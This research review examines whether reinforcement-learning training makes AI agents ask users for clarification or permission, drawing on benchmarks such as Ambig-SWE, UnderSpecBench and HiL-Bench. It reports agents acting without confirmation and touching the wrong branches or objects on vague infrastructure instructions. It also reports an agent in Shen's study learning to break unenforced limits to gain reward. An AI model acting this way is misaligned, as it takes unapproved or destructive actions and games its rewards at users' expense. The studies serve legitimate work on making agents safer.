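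With the 2B model on masked booking tasks, StaGPO averaged 76.8% over three training runs. Ordinary GRPO reached 72.0%, and InfoPO, an existing method that credits turns for the information they bring, reached 74.0%. With the 4B model, StaGPO reached 81.5% and GRPO 74.8%, each in a single run. The StaGPO agent asked more questions than agents trained with other methods from the same starting point, but ran out of turns less often.

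These gains depend on a short round of fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own dialogues. Without it, StaGPO fell to 67.1% on the booking tasks with the 2B model, below GRPO. On masked retail tasks, StaGPO beat GRPO by 16.6 points with the 2B model, but GRPO came within one point of StaGPO when it began with the same fine-tuning. The evidence for StaGPO is much stronger on booking tasks than on retail tasks, where the confirmation problem appeared.

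The evaluation of StaGPO measures success, and the researchers list confirmation among the things their rewards don't capture. There is also some reason to expect the method to discourage confirmation. Suppose two attempts are about to issue the same correct refund. One issues it at once and finishes three turns later, while the other confirms first and finishes four turns later. Their credits are 0.857 and 0.815, so with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the turn that skips confirmation scores about 0.09 higher. The difference is small, but StaGPO applies it to the turn where the agent decides whether to ask.

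### Related training experiments

No published experiment seems to have repeated the before-and-after test of confirmation. A repeat would be valuable because the result comes from one small model, and the study covers only two sizes of one model family. The customers were simulated, the researchers trained several configurations only once, and they didn't set out to measure confirmation.

Voice agents provide a partial counter-example. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench tasks with a simulated caller who spoke aloud. The agent often misheard names and numbers, so gaps arose without artificial masking. On a separately built voice benchmark, the agent made a wrong change to the database in 23% of tasks before training and 10% afterwards. It recovered from mishearing in 62% of tasks, up from 42%, and had learned to ask callers to spell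 their names, although the reward did not refer to spelling.

The two results are compatible. Fan and colleagues counted wrong changes, which lose reward because they leave the database in the wrong state. An agent loses no reward for making a correct change without approval. It could therefore make fewer of the unauthorised changes they measured and still ignore a customer's unclear reply whenever it was confident that the refund was correct.

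Training can also reward an agent based on the customer's reactions. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) raised the reward for a stretch of the agent's work if the simulated customer then confirmed something or supplied requested information, and lowered it if the customer challenged the agent or asked for clarification. Compared with rewarding only the outcome, this raised average success across nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

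Under such a scheme, an agent that asked for approval and received a "yes" could earn credit that it would not get for issuing a refund without asking. In one run with the smaller model, customers' confirmations became more common during training. But customers can confirm many things besides permission to act, and crediting every confirmation could also encourage agents to ask too often. The success rates don't show whether the agents waited for approval before changing the database.

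In the most closely related study, *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained the same 4B model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO on simulated jobs whose instructions set explicit limits, such as how many requests the agent could send to an outside service. The software didn't enforce the limits, and by exceeding them the agent could finish more work and so earn more reward. Rewarding only finished work made the agent break the limits more often. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, yet after 128 updates the agent committed a violation that increased its reward in 97.9% of attempts at a task of this type.

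Shen's agent earned extra reward for breaking a limit, whereas the retail agent gained nothing in its final score by skipping confirmation, so their incentives differed. Shen's remedy may carry over more easily. It subtracted a point whenever the record of an attempt contained a violation, even if the final result was good. On 32 new tasks with changing rules about evidence, an agent trained with this penalty and one trained on the work alone both did all of the required work, but the first did so without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the second.

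The penalty makes compliance the best strategy if it exceeds the extra reward a violation can bring. In the shop, skipping confirmation brings almost no extra reward, so in theory even a small penalty should be enough. To apply it, the software would have to check the conversation as well as the database to determine whether the customer had approved that particular refund before the agent issued it.

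## Whether coding agents ask when someone can answer

Coding agents often act on unclear instructions when they could have asked for clarification. Training without users is one plausible cause, but an agent may also not ask because it wasn't told in its prompt that questions were welcome, or because it found the missing detail elsewhere. Several studies have tested how released models respond to incomplete instructions.

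### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that described the general problem but left out the details an agent would need to fix it. One summary mentions a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 without naming the method. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was, the simulated user answered `Header.fromstring`.

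These summaries are vaguer than most real bug reports. The researchers found that real issues marked as unclear by annotators contained more error messages, code snippets and file references than the summaries did, so the agents had an unusually strong reason to ask.

The team ran six models in OpenHands, an open-source harness, under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and had nobody to ask.
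- **Hidden:** the agent received only the summary, and again had nobody to ask.
- **Interaction:** the agent received the summary and could question a simulated user, who had the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change.

In the Interaction condition, the prompt told the agent to ask questions, because otherwise the models started work on most issues without asking any. Qwen 3 Coder, a large open model, often didn't ask even when told to, so the researchers had to give it an opening stage in which it could only ask questions and wait for replies.

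The answers helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues in the Interaction condition as in the Full condition. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These ratios include issues that the models could have solved from the summary alone, so they overstate what the conversation contributed. The largest improvement over the Hidden condition was 74%.

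All six models still did significantly worse than with the full issue, although the user could have supplied everything in it. Some of the loss came from how they used the answers. Qwen 3 Coder would ask where the relevant files were, then search for them even after being told.

### When asking is optional

Requiring agents to ask questions shows how much the answers help, but not whether the agents would choose to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which asking was optional and each model received a random mix of full issues and summaries. They tested three instructions: a neutral one to ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one to check carefully for gaps before starting, and a strong one that also said the agent's success depended on having every relevant detail.

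In each table cell, the first figure is the share of summaries on which the agent failed to ask. The second is the share of full issues on which it asked unnecessarily.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
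| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

With a few words of instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from rarely asking to nearly always asking when it should. Llama also asked more, but on almost every issue, whether or not information was missing. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger, and nobody has explained why. Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

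The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, reasoning that agents rarely recover if they don't engage early. They observed that the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code before asking, so some of those models' questions may have come too late to count.

King and Flanigan found that agents were similarly sensitive to instructions in their benchmark, where every agent had a tool for messaging the user. With the standard OpenHands instructions, agents rarely sought information and solved 32.9% of tasks on average across four models. With the interactive instructions from *Ambig-SWE* and the same tools, the average rose to 44.1%. GPT-5-mini improved from 34.3% to 54.2%. No model received any further training, so the models must already have had much of the ability to ask useful questions.

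The harness can also separate detecting missing information from coding. *Ask or Assume* reports that, with this separation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4% of a set of underspecified SWE-bench tasks, significantly more than with a standard single agent.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it asks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue, and a model trained to ask useful questions achieved comparable success with 3.0. Newer models may behave differently from the ones in the table. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, among others, but requires every agent to complete a clarification stage before it writes code. It therefore measures how well these models ask questions, but not whether they would ask without being required to.

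### Deleting "the old one"

Guessing is more dangerous when an agent manages servers and shared code than when it fixes a bug, where a wrong guess leads to a failed test. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built from 69 infrastructure tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

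Each task comes with 32 versions of the instruction, which makes 2,208 prompts in all. The versions differ in three respects:

- **Intent:** how clearly the user states the action, on four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely the user identifies the object, on four levels. An explicit instruction names the branch to delete, while a vague one may say "the old one" when several branches fit.
- **Blast radius:** whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system.

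The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32 versions, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

After each run, software checks the record of commands and compares the simulated system's state before and after. An action-boundary violation means the agent changed the wrong object, such as a neighbouring branch, or exceeded the necessary scope, for instance by using an overly broad command on the right branch. A run is a safe success only if the agent carried out the intended action without either kind of violation.

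The agents ran with approval prompts switched off. If an agent took no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral (such as a plan or dry run). A human annotator checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 85.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Violation | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
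| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

These percentages are shares of all runs. Ji and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, a violation rate of 55.8–67.8% among only the runs in which the agent acted.

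Instructions with vague targets caused the most harm. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe successes. With the vaguest instructions, 8.6% were, and 75.1% touched a wrong object. The agents usually picked a plausible file from those around them instead of asking which one the user meant.

The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the potential damage had little effect. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it could have spread. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 42% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 47% when it could have spread.

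Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a vague target gives the agent something specific to ask about, while danger alone does not. A question prompted only by danger would be a request for confirmation, so their result suggests that agents ask "which one?" much more readily than "shall I go ahead?" But the test conditions discouraged requests for confirmation, since approval prompts were off and an agent could reasonably treat an explicit instruction as permission.

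### When the harness offers a way to ask

Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode and 31.8% in Codex, its developer's own harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the agent an explicit tool for asking, whereas in OpenCode the agent has to think of stopping to ask. They didn't isolate the tool's effect, and the two harnesses may also differ in their instructions. Haiku's rate rose only from 38.3% in OpenCode to 44.5% in Claude Code.

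The extra questions didn't make Codex-5.1-mini safer. Its violation rate was about the same in both harnesses, while its safe successes fell by almost ten points, so on balance the questions replaced correct actions rather than mistakes. The scoring explains part of the drop, because a run that ends in a question counts as one in which nothing happened. If a user had replied, some of those questions would presumably have led to the correct action.

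### A supervisor the agent rarely consulted

Giving agents a tool for asking questions may achieve very little. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, studied agents that write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground processes such as carbon storage. These files specify details such as the rock, the fluids and the numerical methods. Normally the agent receives a complete brief and translates it into the program's format.

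For one experiment, the researchers removed information from the briefs of eight tasks. The medium versions left out a total of 89 software and numerical settings. The hard versions also left out physical values that an expert could infer, such as porosity, which brought the total to 184, and cut the text by half. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash running in Claude Code, had a tool for consulting a supervisor, another language model that had the complete brief.

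In 32 trials, the instructions said that each consultation took up the researcher's time and that the agent should infer values when it could. The agent used the consultation tool once. The researchers then ran another 32 trials with instructions that presented inferring and asking as equally acceptable, and the agent again used the tool once.

The agent looked for the missing values in the large library of example files that comes with GEOS, and copied values from similar simulations. For one hard task, Ho and colleagues checked the 26 missing physical and numerical values and found 15 of them in other examples, including the fluid's viscosity, which appeared in 210 files. They conclude that the library was an easier substitute for asking the supervisor, and that studies of whether agents ask can mislead if they ignore such substitutes.

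This is a serious alternative to the explanation from training. A human engineer with the same library might also look there first, and many users would appreciate it. Coding agents often have similar sources, including tests, documentation, the surrounding code and their own memory. Given only the summary of an Ambig-SWE issue about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled what internet standards say about dates and made an assumption that turned out to be right.

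But copying didn't fully replace asking. The generated files are scored from 0 to 1 by their similarity to a correct set. The better-equipped version of the agent scored 0.921 with complete briefs, 0.829 with medium ones and 0.835 with hard ones. Asking might have recovered some of the lost quality. Scores were about the same with and without the supervisor, but the agent almost never asked for answers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the supervisor's answers would have helped.

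Two other explanations fit the same result. DeepSeek-V4 asked in only 1.7% of runs on UnderSpecBench, so its close relative may also seldom ask. Alternatively, agents may overlook any unfamiliar tool. An earlier version of the researchers' system included a working tool for looking up useful notes, and the agent never called it in testing. Ho and colleagues propose blocking all examples of the same type of simulation to see whether the agent then consults the supervisor, which would directly test their explanation.

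### From low asking to harmful training

Some of these researchers link the behaviour to training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take Qwen 3 Coder's failure to ask questions as a sign of fundamental limitations in certain training approaches. Ji and colleagues write that rewarding agents for completing tasks selects for a bias towards action. *ClarEval* attributes inefficient questioning to a lack of simulated users in training.

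Qwen 3 Coder is the best evidence for this view. It ignored three increasingly forceful invitations to ask, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe it as rigidly following the routine of non-interactive SWE-bench tasks. Training on thousands of such tasks could well produce that behaviour. Yet Devstral 2 Small, another open model trained for agentic coding, improved from 26.8% to 42.2% on King and Flanigan's benchmark when given the interactive instructions, while a smaller Qwen 3 Coder model improved by only about two points. Training a model to code therefore does not inevitably make it as unresponsive as the Qwen models.

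The other results are harder to attribute to training. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in one harness as in another, though its weights, and therefore its training, were the same in both. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 81% of the unclear issues under one instruction and 9% under another. If a benchmark tested each model in only one harness with one prompt, readers could easily mistake differences of this size for effects of training.

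In the same harness, Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 1.7%, but the models differ in size, data, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 asked more readily under the neutral instruction than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5. If the newer model had more training on autonomous tasks, which is likely but unconfirmed, that training didn't produce a steady decline in asking.

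The tests also don't show how often the models asked before reinforcement learning. A finished model that asks on 5% of unclear tasks may have asked on 50% before that training, or on 2%. It may also have become better at working out what the user wants, in which case asking less could be an improvement. All of these tests use simulated users or none, so they can't establish how often agents stop for real people. The data on Claude Code's pauses in a later section addresses that more directly.

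### Testing one model before and after

The missing test would start with one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, that already asks reasonable questions. Researchers would train one copy in fully autonomous episodes and another on the same tasks with a simulated user who answers. They would then give the original and both trained copies the same ambiguous tasks, harness and prompt, with a user who can reply. If both trained copies asked fewer questions than the original, the likely cause would be reinforcement learning in general. If only the copy trained autonomously did, the likely cause would be the absence of a user during training.

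Researchers could include clear versions of the ambiguous tasks to see whether a copy had learned to ask about everything. Ho and colleagues' result suggests removing answers that the agent could find in nearby files. Researchers could also check which tasks each copy can solve without asking, so that they don't mistake better guessing for a lost habit of asking. Repeating the test with a strong instruction to ask would help distinguish a lost habit from a lost ability. A few tasks with clear but destructive instructions would separately measure whether each copy asks for confirmation.

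Such a test could use 500 summarised issues. An asking rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a fall of ten points would be easy to detect. Running the training several times would take more resources than running the test.

If anyone has published this comparison for coding agents, it isn't well known. In the retail experiment, Bao and colleagues compared a model before and after training, but their agents trained with a customer present. HiL-Bench, the subject of the next section, includes a training experiment meant to teach agents to get better at asking.

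*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) may be the closest study to this question. Its tasks include finding the functions in a codebase that need changing. Models rewarded only for success gradually got worse at proactive interaction during training. When the reward also covered the quality of interaction, the agent went from asking questions on 50% of vague requests to asking on 100%, and it still asked little when requests were precise. This supports the argument that rewarding success alone can damage an agent's interaction with users. However, the comparison varies the reward and not the presence of a user, so it doesn't test autonomous training. A lower proactivity score also doesn't necessarily mean fewer questions, since the study tracks the number of questions separately.

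Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, have most of what the missing test requires. They trained an open Nvidia model on software tasks with a reward that depended only on hidden tests, then compared it with the original using the same tasks, harness and prompts. The share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark, rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. Their evaluations of the coding model measure only completed work, not whether it asks questions. Running both versions on the Ambig-SWE summaries would provide the comparison before and after autonomous training, but the test would still need a copy trained with a user.

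Mehta and Chen's other results are a reason to try. They trained one copy of the model to answer questions about documents, then tested it on simulated office work, which it had not practised. It completed more tasks than the original model, but the share in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. Another copy, trained on office tools with a reward that dropped when the agent changed something it should have left alone, broke rules less often than the original. The first copy may have broken more rules partly because it got further into the tasks. Even so, training on one kind of work changed how carefully the model behaved in another. A benchmark of finished models would have missed this change because it would have had no earlier version for comparison.

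## HiL-Bench and training agents to ask better questions

If rewarding only the finished task discourages questions, developers could reward the questions as well. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, tried this in a small experiment in April 2026. Its benchmark, HiL-Bench (short for Human-in-the-Loop), measures whether agents notice that they lack information and ask for it. Scale AI's researchers trained a model with a reward based on the benchmark's scoring.

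### Taking out what the agent needs

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks adapted from two older benchmarks. Half are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are from BIRD, where the agent answers a plain-language question by writing an SQL database query. The team chose tasks that strong models could already solve, and annotators edited each one to create three to five gaps, which the team calls blockers.

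In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, as in a request for a count of "quick" pit stops that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, because users may disagree about which countries belong. The remaining 22% are contradictory, like the request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

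The information that fills each gap must not appear anywhere the agent can look, and it must be too specific to guess. Annotators had to reject any gap that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as three retries. These rules prevent the kind of workaround that Ho and colleagues found, where the agent copied missing values from example files. The team kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions solved it at most 5% of the time and at least one model given all the missing information came close to 90%.

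Many gaps only become visible once the agent starts work. It may not realise that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could only read the SQL requests.

The agent asks questions by calling a tool named `ask_human`, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles them instead of a human. The model compares each question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question can resolve at most one gap, and a very broad question resolves none. Compared with human judgements, the model was right about 97% of the questions it accepted, and it accepted 91% of those it should have.

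### How far success falls

The researchers gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted the task as a success if any attempt worked. In the table, the first figure in each success column is the result with all the answers supplied in advance, and the second is the result with the gaps in place and the tool available.

| Model | SQL success | Coding success | Gaps found (SQL / coding) | Useful questions (SQL / coding) |
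|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 5% | 67% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 17% | 67% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 35% | 85% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 39% | 69% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

The paper summarises this as a fall from 75–89% to 4–24% across the two domains, but averaging the table's figures gives 77–87% with full information, so the first range is slightly too wide. The agents also had more encouragement to ask questions than many products give. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve.

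Much of the drop in success comes from the benchmark's design, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An SQL task has about four gaps. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each one would find all four in 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps and solved 39% of the tasks, close to that estimate. The share of gaps found is therefore a better guide to how well an agent asks than the drop in success.

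Newer models don't always ask less. In a fuller table in the same paper, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the coding tasks and found 55% of the gaps, compared with 1% and 27% for GPT-5.4. The results don't show what OpenAI changed between the two.

Some of the paper's claims about how models fail rest on few cases. One widely repeated finding is that in 45% of its "alignment" failures, Claude recognised it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That is nine of 20 SQL failures, all from runs in which Claude had no tool for asking questions. When Claude had the tool, the share was 40%, or eight of 20, and this figure is more relevant to whether the model would ask.

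Stronger instructions can raise success rates considerably without any training. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran the tasks in commercial harnesses, first with default settings. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 7% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on 3%. The agents rarely used their built-in tools for asking questions, sometimes because the harness discouraged or prevented questions once implementation had begun. The researchers then added a second asking tool and much stronger instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask. Codex then succeeded on 53% of tasks and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, while Claude Code succeeded on only 15%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

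### A score that penalises silence and over-asking

HiL-Bench rates an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two fractions:

precision = useful questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks eight questions. Four are useful, each about a different gap, and four are irrelevant. Precision is 4/8 = 0.5 and recall is 4/5 = 0.8, so Ask-F1 is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62.

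An agent that asks nothing resolves no gaps and scores zero. An agent that asks one useful question has perfect precision, but its recall is only 0.2, so it scores 0.33. Another agent might ask 50 questions to resolve the same four gaps. Its recall is still 0.8, but its precision falls to 0.08 and its score to 0.145. An ordinary average of precision and recall would have given it 0.44. The score is instead their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't make up for dozens of useless questions by eventually covering everything.

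When every useful question concerns a different gap, the formula simplifies to twice the number of useful questions divided by the number of questions plus the number of gaps. In the example, that is 8/13. Another question therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being useful is more than half the current score, or about 31% here. Ask-F1 discourages questions that are unlikely to be useful, but only crudely. It leaves out how much harm a wrong guess would do and how busy the user is, which are both factors in the rule that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proposed.

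### Training a model on its questions

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Ask-F1 gives one number at the end of a task, which is little for the model to learn from, so they replaced it with a reward that responds to each question:

- 0.3 for a question that targets a gap
- −0.1 for an irrelevant question or one about a gap already resolved
- at the end, the fraction of the task's gaps that the agent found

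The agent that asks eight questions on a task with five gaps would earn 1.2 for its useful questions, lose 0.4 for the others and receive 0.8 at the end, for a total of 1.6. An agent that asks nothing would get zero, and one that resolves all five gaps with five questions would get 2.5. The agent that asks 50 questions would get −2.6.

This reward penalizes useless questions less than Ask-F1 does. In a task with five gaps, finding another gap adds 0.5 (0.3 at once and 0.2 at the end), and a useless question subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a one-in-six chance of being useful. The researchers chose this imbalance to encourage the model to explore what it could ask.

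Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks in each domain. Precision and recall both improved. *HiL-Bench*, a post on the company's website, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on coding. It also says that success rates "rose in lockstep" but gives no figures for them. With 30 tasks, one extra success raises the rate by 3.3 points, so a modest rise could easily be noise. The Ask-F1 gains are more reliable because each set of tasks contains more than 100 gaps.

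The rise in success is still informative, because the reward did not depend on whether the code or the query worked. A model could have earned full reward by asking the right questions and ignoring the answers. If it completed more tasks anyway, it was probably using the answers.

Each copy also improved in the domain it hadn't trained on, though by less than in its own. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. It may instead have learned how to get answers from `ask_human`. The two domains share the tool, the judging model, the harness and the style of the gaps. These similarities would help a model that had only learned to phrase questions more specifically. Testing the trained copies with a different simulated user would help distinguish the two explanations.

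The experiment also leaves over-asking largely untested, because every task had at least three gaps and asking was therefore always right at some point. Vijayvargiya and colleagues included complete instructions in their tests, and found that Llama, when encouraged to ask questions, did so for nearly all of them. A model trained on HiL-Bench might do the same, since the penalty for a useless question is small and its training included no tasks where it was best not to ask.

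The experiment also doesn't recreate the pressure that would train a model to ask less, because the annotators removed the tasks that a guess can sometimes solve. On the remaining tasks, even a reward for success alone would favour asking, although a weak model might succeed too rarely to learn from it. To test this pressure, a developer would have to mix tasks like these into ordinary coding training, where guessing is often rewarded, and check whether the model still asks. Shi and colleagues ran the equivalent test for "I don't know" with unanswerable problems, but nobody seems to have done it with HiL-Bench.

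Even so, this is good evidence that developers can train an agent to ask for missing information. The same approach failed in the retail experiment, where small bonuses for repairing gaps had no effect. The HiL-Bench reward was larger and each task had several gaps, so attempts at the same task would often have earned different rewards, giving the agent more to learn from.

### UserRL: rewarding what the conversation achieves

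The HiL-Bench reward needs a list of the gaps in every task, but an earlier method does not. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments in which an agent must get something from a simulated user. In one, it plans a trip for a traveller with unstated preferences. In others, it guesses what object the user is thinking of or works out the hidden twist in a story. They trained models on five environments and kept three for testing.

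In the guessing game, a question that rules out half the possibilities earns no immediate reward. When the researchers rewarded each turn only for its immediate result, most turns got zero and training collapsed. Their best method gave every turn in an attempt the same score, based on how much progress the whole attempt made and how soon. Progress on turn *j* is multiplied by γ^(*j*−1), where γ is at most 1. If γ were 0.9, a correct answer would be worth 0.81 on the third turn and 0.66 on the fifth. Questions therefore earn credit when they lead to success, but slightly less if they delay it.

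This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score across the environments from 0.29 to 0.53, and its travel score from 0.14 to 0.51. Some of that gain probably came from learning to use the environments' tools, which were difficult even for strong commercial models. Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. Without this stage, their progress stalled early.

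The results are less encouraging for clarifying questions. In one of the environments kept for testing, the agent must uncover what the user really wants from a vague request. The untrained 4B model scored 1.74. After training, it scored 1.81 with the best method and between 1.60 and 1.74 with the other three. The untrained model may have had little room to improve, since the best score by any model was 1.90. But the clear gains were in other environments, so Qian and colleagues offer weaker evidence than HiL-Bench that asking skills carry over to new kinds of task.

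Training can also improve an agent's questioning by teaching it to ask the user fewer questions. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants a different size of boots and has forgotten both the order number and the email address. An untrained agent asks for these details 16 times and never changes the order. A trained agent uses the shopper's name and postcode to find the account, and then the order.

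Levy and colleagues trained the part of the agent that chooses questions, using tasks where each question is a search query. At a given point in a task, their software tried eight alternative questions, followed each to the end of the task, and trained the model to prefer those that led to more of the needed evidence. Without further training, the model more than doubled the success rate of a simulated retail agent, which also asked fewer questions. The model learned what to ask more readily than when to stop. A count of questions to the user would not have shown the improvement, and might have shown only that the agent asked less.

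### When an answer still helps

The HiL-Bench reward gives the same 0.3 for a question on the second step as for one on the last, when the agent may already have written the wrong program. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much timing matters. They took 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the agent's work. The agent couldn't ask for this information and instead received it in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

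The researchers distinguished between types of missing information, including goals (what the user wants produced) and inputs (where to find the data). The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, depending on how far through the task the agent received the information.

| Missing information | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
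| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, office tasks | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Goal, coding tasks | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, coding tasks | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal almost immediately was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% of the way through, learning it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to commitment, meaning that an answer helps less when more of the agent's actions depend on the missing fact. A wrong goal affects almost everything the agent does afterward, whereas an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find it by searching the database.

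The first row covers only 18 combinations of task and model, so the drop from 78% to 50% is a drop from 14 successes to 9. The other benchmarks don't show such a sharp drop. The office tasks were so hard that timing made no visible difference. Late information still helped on coding tasks, where an agent told the goal 90% of the way through succeeded more often than one never told. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that information arriving after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking.

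The researchers also let three models choose whether and when to ask questions in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing. Gulati and colleagues judge that these questions came too late to clarify goals, but the early deadline for such questions comes from the tool-use tasks. These sessions used the office tasks, where no deadline was visible.

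An agent can't always ask at the start, as Claude's 11% on HiL-Bench without access to the database shows. A sensible agent would check the goal before doing anything and ask about other gaps as soon as they appear. Training could encourage this by giving a smaller reward for a late question, much as UserRL discounts late progress, but neither training experiment tested whether that makes agents ask earlier.

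### Permission and real people

None of these studies rewards asking for permission, and HiL-Bench training may even discourage it. An agent that has resolved every gap might still ask, "This will delete the old records. Shall I go ahead?" That question targets no gap on the list, so the tool would presumably reply "irrelevant question" and the agent would lose 0.1. The benchmark's tasks rarely call for such a question, and the researchers didn't measure whether the trained model asked fewer of them. But a developer who adopted this reward to make agents consult users more could end up with an agent that asks good questions about the specification but asks for confirmation less often.

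One of the UserRL environments uses τ-bench's scoring, which doesn't depend on whether the customer gave approval. Gulati and colleagues did no training, and their timing results can't be applied to confirmation, because information that arrives late may still save some of the work, but approval is useful only before the action.

Little of this research involved real people. HiL-Bench used the Llama judge throughout, and the timing and retail studies also simulated the users who answered questions. Qian and colleagues tested their trained models with people, but only in two guessing games. In the hidden-object game, the 4B model scored 0.61 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.78 with people. GPT-4o tended to answer "Yes" or "No", while people treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints.

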